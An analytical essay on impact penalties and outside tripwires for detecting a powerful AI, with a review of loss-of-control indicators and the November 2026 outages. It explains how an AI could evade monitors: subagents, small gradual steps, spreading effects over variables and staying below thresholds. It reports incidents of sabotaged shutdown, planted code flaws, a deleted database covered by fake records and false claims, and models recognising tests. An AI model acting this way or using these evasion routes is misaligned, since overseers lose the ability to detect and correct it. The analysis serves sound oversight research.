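Each AI's objective covers only worlds in which the other never started. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other AI's coordinate, so supplying one coordinate has little impact. In the actual world both AIs supply their coordinates and the laser hits the asteroid. The method would fail if Alice and Bob were robots that could see each other, because each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on.

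Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs could also have a large, unintended combined impact. Making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others would address this, but they describe it as a patch for one problem and don't rule out other problems.

An AI can also create subagents, other systems that pursue its goals. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong points out that subagents defeat many simple restrictions. An AI with a limit on its computing time could use that time to build a subagent without the limit, and switching off the original AI would then achieve little.

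Designers can't simply ban subagents, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of one. Armstrong wonders whether the definition should include a corporation, a persuaded employee, or a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. *Tackling the subagent problem* warns that an imperfect definition would encourage an AI to build something just outside it.

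An AI could also game a rule about influence. Suppose designers require that an AI's project collapse if the AI stops. According to the same post, the AI would then have a reason to build powerful subagents that carefully reversed their own influence if anyone destroyed the AI. This would satisfy the rule, even though the subagents could be as powerful as before.

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* indicates that an agent can use subagents to become more powerful than a penalty on its abilities would otherwise allow, but not to become weaker than the penalty allows. This defeats much of the purpose of attainable utility preservation, which is to keep the agent's power low. Relative reachability is less affected because it is mainly meant to stop an agent from losing options.

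Armstrong sees an advantage in a penalty on changes in the world also covering subagents, but warns that this may not be robust. If the definition of influence has a gap, any remaining subagents could exploit it.

An outside alarm on Io has the same advantage and doesn't require a definition of a subagent. If ten systems each speed up the moon by a fifth of the threshold, their combined effect is twice the threshold and the alarm sounds. The systems would have to spread their effects over different variables to avoid triggering it.

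People could try to detect such small shifts by combining many readings. Suppose each of a million variables shifts by a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the forecast errors are normal and independent. If people knew the direction of every shift, they could give each reading the sign of its shift and add them up, and the total would be ten standard deviations from its forecast. If they didn't know the directions, they could add up the squared deviations, but that total would be less than a tenth of a standard deviation from its forecast. They would need about five billion variables to raise the difference to five standard deviations.

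A very long list of readings could reveal influence too faint to show in any single reading. But real errors are rarely independent, and small correlations among billions of readings could easily hide the pattern.

### Gradual change

A system can also divide a large change into small steps to keep each step below a threshold. How much this reduces the penalty depends on the baseline and on how the penalty grows with the size of a change. The table shows the penalties for an AI that makes a total change of 10 units, when each step is compared only with the state just before it.

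| How the AI makes the change (illustration) | Penalty equal to the size of each step | Penalty equal to the square of each step | Penalty that ignores steps below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 steps of 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 steps of 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

A penalty equal to the size of each step gives the AI no reason to go slowly. A penalty that grows faster than the step size does, and so does one that ignores small steps, although designers might choose the first to punish large changes severely and the second to ignore noise. If the penalty instead compares the final state with a world in which the AI never ran, a total change of 10 units counts as 10 however many steps the AI took.

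A moving baseline can also miss delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase has become part of the baseline. They correct this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing after each action. This accounts for the vase's later breaking, but an agent can still make a long series of small changes if the penalty treats each one as negligible.

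Similarly, suppose astronomers set an alarm to sound if Io's spin differs from the previous year's by more than one part in a million. A system that speeds up the spin by 0.9 parts in a million each year would never trigger it, even though the total change would reach nine parts in a million after ten years. If the astronomers instead compared each year's spin with a forecast fixed at the start, the alarm would sound in the second year.

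But the errors in a fixed forecast build up. If they are independent from year to year, their total after a century is typically only ten times the error after one year, while the effect of a steady push is a hundred times as large, so the push will eventually stand out. If astronomers have slightly misjudged the tides on Io, however, the error can grow as fast as the effect of the push. Waiting won't separate the two, so astronomers would need a better model of the tides.

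Going slowly also has a disadvantage for the system. At 0.9 parts in a million a year, increasing Io's spin by 1% would take about 11,000 years. A system whose goals required mining the moon quickly could not stay below the threshold, but one whose main goals did not involve Io would lose little by leaving it almost alone.

### Tuning the penalty

If the penalty's weight, μ, is too large, the AI does nothing, and if it is too small, the penalty no longer restrains the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large μ and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that this doesn't seem especially safe, because the AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and the next one might lead straight to dangerous behaviour.

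The table shows how this could happen. In each case the AI can do nothing, do its job in the ordinary way, or take over the world to do the job slightly better. Doing nothing earns no reward and has no impact.

| Situation (illustration) | Ordinary work | Takeover | Values of μ at which the AI does ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work earns half the reward | u = 0.5, R = 10 | u = 1, R = 15 | None |
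| Takeover has a much larger impact | u = 0.5, R = 10 | u = 1, R = 100 | About 0.006 to 0.05 |
| Ordinary work earns nearly all the reward | u = 0.99, R = 10 | u = 1, R = 15 | About 0.002 to 0.099 |
| Takeover hides most of its impact | u = 0.99, R = 10 | u = 1, R = 5 | None |

In the top row, ordinary work becomes better than doing nothing only once μ falls below 0.05, but the AI already prefers a takeover once μ falls below about 0.067. Designers can create a safe range of μ by finding a measure that gives the takeover a much larger R, or by setting a modest job that ordinary work almost completes. The second remedy is why Armstrong's example has a limit of a thousand paperclips.

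Neither remedy helps in the bottom row. Because the AI holds the variables steady, the takeover looks less disruptive than ordinary work, and the takeover still earns slightly more reward. The AI therefore either does nothing or takes over, whatever the value of μ, so designers would have to change the measure itself.

Even if an AI behaves well, there may be no value of μ, the weight on the penalty, that makes it both safe and useful. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news of the AI's having acted might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. If the AI can foresee this, every useful action carries a large penalty. Lowering μ enough to permit useful work might also permit dangerous actions.

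Overman and Bayati adjust the weight as harm occurs, so they don't have to guess it. In their software test, an agent sometimes received secret instructions to plant a security flaw in its work. Always choosing the most cautious solution produced working code for 12% of 300 tasks and let through no planted flaws. With no penalty, the agent solved 29% of the tasks, but 55% of the chosen solutions had a planted flaw. With a target flaw rate of 5%, the actual rate was 5.0% and the agent solved 14.3% of the tasks.

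This is good evidence that a usable middle setting can exist, although in this test it prevented most of the extra work that the unrestrained agent could do. Overman and Bayati also say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A takeover might leave nobody able to raise the weight afterwards.

Their mathematics also shows that concealment makes the penalty's weight harder to tune. Suppose a harmful action can earn at most 1 more than the cautious default, and overseers give it a penalty score of at least κ. A weight of 1/κ is then enough to rule the action out. If κ is 0.5, a weight of 2 is enough. If the action looks so harmless that κ is 0.001, the weight has to be 1,000, which could also rule out nearly all useful work.

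### How an outside alarm differs

An outside alarm has a threshold instead of μ. A badly chosen threshold causes missed or false alarms, but it doesn't change what the AI is trying to achieve. People can therefore adjust it from experience without the risk that a small change will make a takeover attractive.

A system has a reason to evade an alarm only if it knows about the alarm and wants to avoid discovery. Many systems would want to avoid discovery, since they couldn't pursue most goals if people shut them down. Whether they know about the alarm depends partly on whether the list of variables is secret, since a capable system could read a published one.

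Keeping the whole list secret would make it harder for governments to agree in advance on how to respond. They could publish the response and the kind of evidence that would trigger it, while keeping some of the quantities private. That would offer limited protection against a system that could find out what the observatories were measuring.

Designers should also avoid using the same quantities for both a penalty and an alarm. An AI penalized for changes to Io's spin would have a direct reason to keep the spin at its forecast value, even during a takeover. A reading that matched the forecast would then be even weaker evidence that no dangerous system existed.

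### Whether billions of variables would be enough

One commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that a long enough list would make evasion too hard, citing Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes unreliable once somebody has a reason to game it. Armstrong replied that this happens mainly when an indicator is much simpler than the thing it measures. He said a list could contain more measurements than the AI's source code has bits, but admitted that this would guarantee nothing.

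Another commenter proposed a test in which one group of people would design a network of constraints and a much more intelligent person would search for a loophole. The commenter guessed that if the gap were three standard deviations, each attempt would have about a 1% chance of success. With one attempt every three days, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 71%. Armstrong said he didn't know what would happen, but he expected the searcher to do much better if partial success were possible.

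The estimate was a guess. The commenter assumed that the searcher could fail many times and that the designers would leave the constraints unchanged after each attempt. An AI might not get a second attempt if people discovered the first, but it could test many plans in its own model of the world before trying any.

Tracking more variables helps most when a system would have to avoid disturbing each one separately. Suppose its plan has a 99% chance of leaving any given variable undisturbed, and these chances are independent. It would leave all the variables undisturbed about 37% of the time if there were a hundred, about once in 23,000 attempts if there were a thousand, and almost never if there were a million.

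The calculation changes if a system might gain control of all the variables together. Let c be the chance of that, q the chance of leaving any one variable undisturbed without such control, and n the number of variables. The chance of evasion is then

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

If c is 0.1% and q is 99%, a list of a thousand variables reduces the chance of evasion to about 0.104%. Extending the list to a billion reduces it only to 0.1%, because the extra variables don't make complete control less likely.

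In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI in control of the world that could keep every variable, including the billionth, on its expected course.

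## Which quantities would give warning in time

An alarm is useful only if it sounds before a system has taken control of the world. When a quantity is harder to influence, fewer things other than a powerful system could have changed it, so people can be more confident that the alarm is real. But the system also needs more power to change it, so the alarm comes later. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the point when people can no longer intervene. For a quantity as hard to influence as the spin of Jupiter's moon Io, the lead time can be negative, meaning the alarm comes after that point.

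### A system that doubles every month

Suppose an AI system controls 1 gigawatt (GW) of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and doubles that every month. Humanity uses about 20,000 GW on average, so the system matches it after about 14 doublings. Speeding up Io's spin by 1% takes 1.9 × 10²⁴ joules. Delivering that much energy within a year requires 60 million GW, which the system reaches only after about 26 doublings.

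The table assumes that people lose the ability to intervene in month 14, when the system controls as much energy as everyone else combined, but they could easily lose it sooner.

| What sets off the alarm (illustration) | Power needed | Month in which the system has it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained use of 1% of the world's electricity | 36 GW | 5 | 9 months |
| Unexplained use of 10% of the world's energy | 2,000 GW | 11 | 3 months |
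| Io's spin rises by one part in a million within a year | 6,000 GW | 13 | 1 month |
| Io's spin rises by 1% within a year | 60 million GW | 26 | −12 months |

The two rows for Io are optimistic because they count from the month when the system could begin. If the system kept doubling while it worked, it would need about three more months to finish, so even the alarm set at one part in a million would come too late.

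By month 26, the system would have about two-fifths as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth. If it used that energy on Earth, the waste heat would eventually warm the planet by tens of degrees. People would then learn about the system from temperature measurements well before astronomers noticed anything unusual about Io.

A lower threshold would take less power to reach, but the change would be too small for any telescope on Earth to see. Speeding up Io's spin by one part in a billion within a year takes only 6 GW, which the system has by month 3. After a year at that faster spin, a point on Io's equator would be only about two metres from where it would otherwise be, even if Jupiter's gravity didn't pull it back. The system would also have to get machinery to Io, which could take years.

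The illustration also assumes that the system doubles steadily, although power stations and factories usually take years to build, and that it puts all its energy into Io's spin without waste. The rock-throwing machine described earlier would need 17 times as much energy, which adds about four doublings. A slower system would give people more time before it reached the stage shown here at month 14, but it wouldn't make Io a better alarm. If the system doubled once a year, the 1% alarm would come 12 years too late instead of 12 months.

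The general relation is

L = T log₂(P_c / P_a) − d

where L is the lead time, T is the doubling time, P_c is the power at which people lose control, P_a is the power that sets off the alarm, and d is the delay before anyone sees the reading. For 1% of the world's electricity and a doubling time of one month, the first term is about nine months. If the electricity figures come out three months late, six months remain. If the system doubles every week, the first term shrinks to nine weeks and the same delay uses up all of it.

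When a system grows fast, quick measurement gives more warning than sensitive measurement. Halving the detection threshold gains only one doubling time, which is a week in the faster case, while publishing the figures daily instead of quarterly gains nearly three months.

### Influence that needs little energy

A system can also gain power by taking over what other people own. Suppose it controls 1,000 computers and phones and doubles that number every month by exploiting software flaws. It would control a billion after 20 months, and the world's energy use would hardly change, because the devices were already on. If it persuaded the operators of a power grid to follow its advice, it would control many gigawatts without building anything.

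The order of the alarms in the table then no longer holds. Such a system could pass the point of no return without triggering any alarm based on energy, including the one on Io. To detect it, people would have to measure something that persuasion or software changes, such as network traffic, payments, or who has permission to operate a machine.

Defenders can make these routes harder to use unnoticed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes work at the research organisation RAND on security rules that rely on physical and mathematical limits. The rules are meant to close off routes that are hard to detect, so that even a superintelligent system would have to use routes with a significant risk of failure or detection. Persuading people is one such route, since anyone the system approaches might report it.

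There is also some evidence that a chatbot's influence on people leaves measurable traces. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) cites an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before major outlets reported the problem. But researchers found this by looking back, when they already knew what to look for, so it doesn't show that anyone would have noticed the rise at the time.

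### Quantities of middling difficulty

These limits favour quantities that are harder to influence than an ordinary share price but easier than Io's spin. They should be hard enough to move that a large unexplained change is unusual, and tied closely enough to what a growing system needs that the system would disturb them early. Electricity use, computing capacity, financial flows and the operation of critical infrastructure all fit this description.

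Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced AI would need to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and robots. The list is a guide to what people could shut off in an emergency, but they could also measure the things on it. An AI can't do without computers and electricity, though it may have no use for Io.

People also change all of these quantities, so the raw totals are noisy. The part of a total that nobody can account for is a better signal. Suppose a country uses 32 GW on average, and the weather moves this by 5%, or 1.6 GW, from week to week. That variation would hide an extra 1 GW user. But if engineers can compare the power that stations supply with the power that customers' meters record, and the usual error is only 0.5%, a 1 GW gap is more than six times that error. This works only if the user bypasses the meters. A system that paid for metered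 power through a front company would leave no gap, and investigators would have to ask what the company did.

The equivalent check for computing capacity is to compare the chips manufacturers have sold with the chips known owners are running. The Singapore Consensus recommends research on monitoring cloud services and hardware, and on building tools into chips to certify who is running what, where and how much. Well-designed tools could do this without revealing trade secrets. They would help little with older chips, or with a system spread across millions of hijacked phones.

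Payments usually leave records at two institutions, which makes them harder to erase than a single sensor reading. But human fraud and tax evasion also produce unexplained payments, probably many more than dangerous optimization would. Failures of critical infrastructure are easier to notice than unexplained payments, but they generally come later, after something has already gone wrong.

Quantities that are moderately hard to influence change often enough for people to learn how often an alarm would sound for ordinary reasons. This is an advantage over Io, for which people have to guess the false alarm rate.

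A single alarm proves little. Suppose an alarm on electricity has an 80% chance of sounding in a year if a dangerous system exists and a 10% chance if none does, so the likelihood ratio is 8. If the prior probability of such a system is 0.1%, one alarm raises it to only about 0.8%. Three independent alarms of this kind would raise it to about 34%, and five to about 97%.

In practice the alarms wouldn't be independent. If a war or a fuel crisis set off all five alarms once a century, all five together would raise the probability to only about 3%. So someone has to check for a shared cause before treating several alarms as proof. This is at least possible with electricity and finance, because wars and fuel crises are easy to notice.

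### What institutions now propose to watch

Researchers who study warnings of lost control have mostly looked at how AI systems behave, rather than at hard-to-influence quantities. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published in February for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, contains the most detailed scheme. Its method, called Indications and Warning, comes from the intelligence agencies. An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening.

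The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized resource acquisition, goal misgeneralization (competently pursuing the wrong goal) and drift in a model's behaviour. These feed into a severity scale.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in systems that people are using, or several research findings that agree |
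| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and harm spreads on a large scale |

All seven indicators concern the AI's own behaviour. Only resource acquisition is mainly about outside assets, and even there the suggested evidence is close to the system: odd requests to other software, unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission, or attempts to copy data out. The scale includes effects on the outside world mainly at its top levels. Level 4 includes measurable harm, and Level 5 includes cascading effects on critical infrastructure.

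Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't explain why they leave out quantities such as electricity use. Part of the reason is that their definition limits indicators to behaviours of AI systems. Another may be that they expect control to slip away gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) with the researchers opens with doubt that loss of control would begin overnight with a dramatic blackout. Yet the Cold War analysts who developed the method watched the outside world for troop deployments and buildups of military equipment, which are middling quantities in much the same sense.

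According to Verma, the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The report warns that by Level 4 such systems may already be in wide use and may act too fast for people to contain them. So the scale refers to the outside world only at about the point where a warning may come too late.

The levels also leave room for argument, whereas a tripwire needs a rule that people can't reinterpret afterwards. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in this case: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case also involved concealment and measurable harm, so it meets every condition in the table for Level 4 except widespread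 incidents. The researchers don't make clear whether all the conditions must hold, and they decline to say what level the world has reached.

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs. The three they mention (deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication) are again things an AI does. They note that detection depends on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with few independent checks. But they advise governments to share information about computing resources, and warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

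The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a section on monitoring what surrounds AI systems. It sets six research priorities:

- how developers use AI internally
- who uses cloud computing and hardware
- which users may be malicious or vulnerable
- how people use models over time
- where AI-generated content comes from
- where models come from

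| Document | Items | About AI behaviour | About the surroundings of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 7 indicators | 7 | 0 |
| Somani and colleagues | 3 warning signs | 3 | 0 |
| Singapore Consensus | 6 monitoring priorities | 0 | 6 |

The count is approximate, since research on internal use would also record cases in which an AI subverted its controls. But even the six priorities in the last row concern only the AI industry and its users, not general features of the world such as a national grid or a payment system. Elsewhere, the Singapore Consensus describes AI's effects on society as too diffuse to measure with much confidence, which is a reason for caution. It also concedes that determined people can get around most monitoring of the AI industry.

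Behavioural signs have the advantage that they can appear before a system has any power. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. No quantity in the outside world would have revealed that tendency. But a model may behave well because it recognises a test. The Singapore Consensus reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it could draw no reliable conclusion about the model's alignment.

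Tests can reveal a bad tendency in a weak system, while unexplained computing or electricity use can reveal a strong system that passed its tests or that nobody tested.

### Acting on an uncertain alarm

Early alarms are uncertain, so the response has to be one that people can afford to get wrong. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right, C the cost of responding to a false alarm, and B the net benefit of responding to a real one. Responding is worthwhile if

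p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 1,000 in some unit. An inquiry that costs 1 is worthwhile if p is above 0.1%, so the electricity alarm alone, which puts p at 0.8%, would justify it. A network shutdown that costs 500 is worthwhile only if p is at least 33%, so five alarms that might share a cause, which put p at 3%, would not justify it.

Gruetzemacher's plan for emergencies has a similar structure. It begins with monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems, moves on to cutting off networks and computing, and ends with shutting down power and industry, which would itself do catastrophic damage. For accidents, such as AI agents that interact too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. They work without a human decision, and people can reset them quickly after a false alarm.

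A temporary pause suits quantities that are moderately hard to influence. For example, a sudden, unexplained jump in a data centre's computing could trigger a one-hour pause on new jobs there. Several false alarms a year would be tolerable. An adversarial AI might learn to stay just below the limit, so Gruetzemacher reserves a planned series of escalating measures for that case.

Someone still has to decide when to escalate, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. That decision would fit in the "surveillance and warning" phase, one of four in China's general emergency law. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has adopted the same four phases for AI emergencies.

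In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) worry that vague definitions will lead to false alarms. They rank 12 scenarios by economic damage, and use a US government threshold for national-level events to separate minor deviations from serious losses of control. Economic damage can be measured in the outside world, but it appears only after the harm has begun, so it is better for judging how serious an incident was than for predicting one.

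### The outages of November 2026

The week of 11 to 17 November 2026 gave some idea of how people would react to an alarm of this kind. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the payroll company Workday and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had technical failures, and a rocket failed to put 40 Amazon satellites into orbit. A communications fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also stopped flights across the United States for hours. *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) puts the number of grounded flights at 20,000.

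Many people suspected AI. On 17 November, Fortune said in a headline that the White House was starting to admit that "rogue AI" was attacking bank accounts and airline tickets. The same day, Nissen (2026), in *Is it AI?*, noted that the public had little evidence because the companies had released few details. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought the outages were probably unrelated, but that the weaknesses behind them might be related.

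The official explanations were ordinary. Frank reports that Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and a later network change, and found no sign of malicious activity. Workday traced its problems to a disaster-recovery system. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), quotes the Trump administration as seeing "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

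AI did have an indirect role. Grantham-Philips and colleagues explain that AI tools are finding so many security flaws that organisations are rushing to fix them, and hasty fixes can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage, while Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own outage. An alarm on critical infrastructure would therefore have been a false warning of a dangerous system, but it would have detected a real effect of AI.

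Officials rejected the idea of an attack within about a week. That was quick compared with the years astronomers have spent on some unexplained signals, but a week would use up most of the lead time against a system that doubled every few days. The answer also came largely from the affected organisations' own investigations, which outsiders couldn't check.

### What baseline data would have helped

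The most basic missing figure was how often so many large organisations fail in the same week by chance. If failures of this size happened independently and averaged one a week, five or more would fall in the same week about once in five years. At an average of two a week, this would happen nearly three times a year. Without a count that uses the same definition every week, nobody can tell which average is closer.

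Nield (2026), in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'*, calls one week the worst for major outages in 13 years. One of the roughly 680 weeks in that period had to be the worst, so the record alone is not cause for alarm.

The calculation also shows how AI could make such weeks more common without any attack. If rushed patching doubled the average from one failure a week to two, weeks with at least five failures would become 14 times as frequent, even if the failures were independent.

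Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that Downdetector, a site where users report problems, received 6.4 million US reports in a week. Its research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend, while Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush to patch software. A falling trend is some evidence that patching has not raised the overall failure rate, though patching could still have caused particular failures. But user reports are a poor measure of that rate, because one outage at a popular service can produce more reports than a hundred outages at obscure ones.

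Other figures made ordinary causes likely from the start. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) cites a report by the software company Splunk that attributes 43% of downtime events to problems with networks and other IT systems. A commentary by Shivaram Rajgopal in Fortune says that the FAA already knew that 51 of its 138 systems were unsustainable. Anyone who knew this beforehand would have needed much less persuading that the FAA's network could fail by itself.

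Records of software changes would probably have settled more than any of these. Suppose a large organisation makes a significant change to its systems on one day in three. The chance that five failures would all begin on such days by coincidence is 1 in 243. Investigators could also look at organisations that had installed the same updates without trouble. If the records noted whether AI had found the flaw each patch was meant to fix, investigators could estimate how much of the disruption came from AI's discoveries.

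Timing would have to be exact, but the sources disagree about when Microsoft's outage began. Grantham-Philips and colleagues give 11 November, and Frank gives 12 November. A list of shared suppliers and software would have shown whether one fault could have affected several of the victims. Logs of what AI agents had done on the affected systems would have addressed the public's main suspicion directly, although a system able to break into those networks might also have been able to alter the logs.

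Companies have good reasons not to publish such records, which could show attackers where to strike. They could instead give the records in confidence to an investigator who releases only the findings. The Singapore Consensus recommends shared reporting of AI incidents and notes that competing aircraft manufacturers already pool their accident data.
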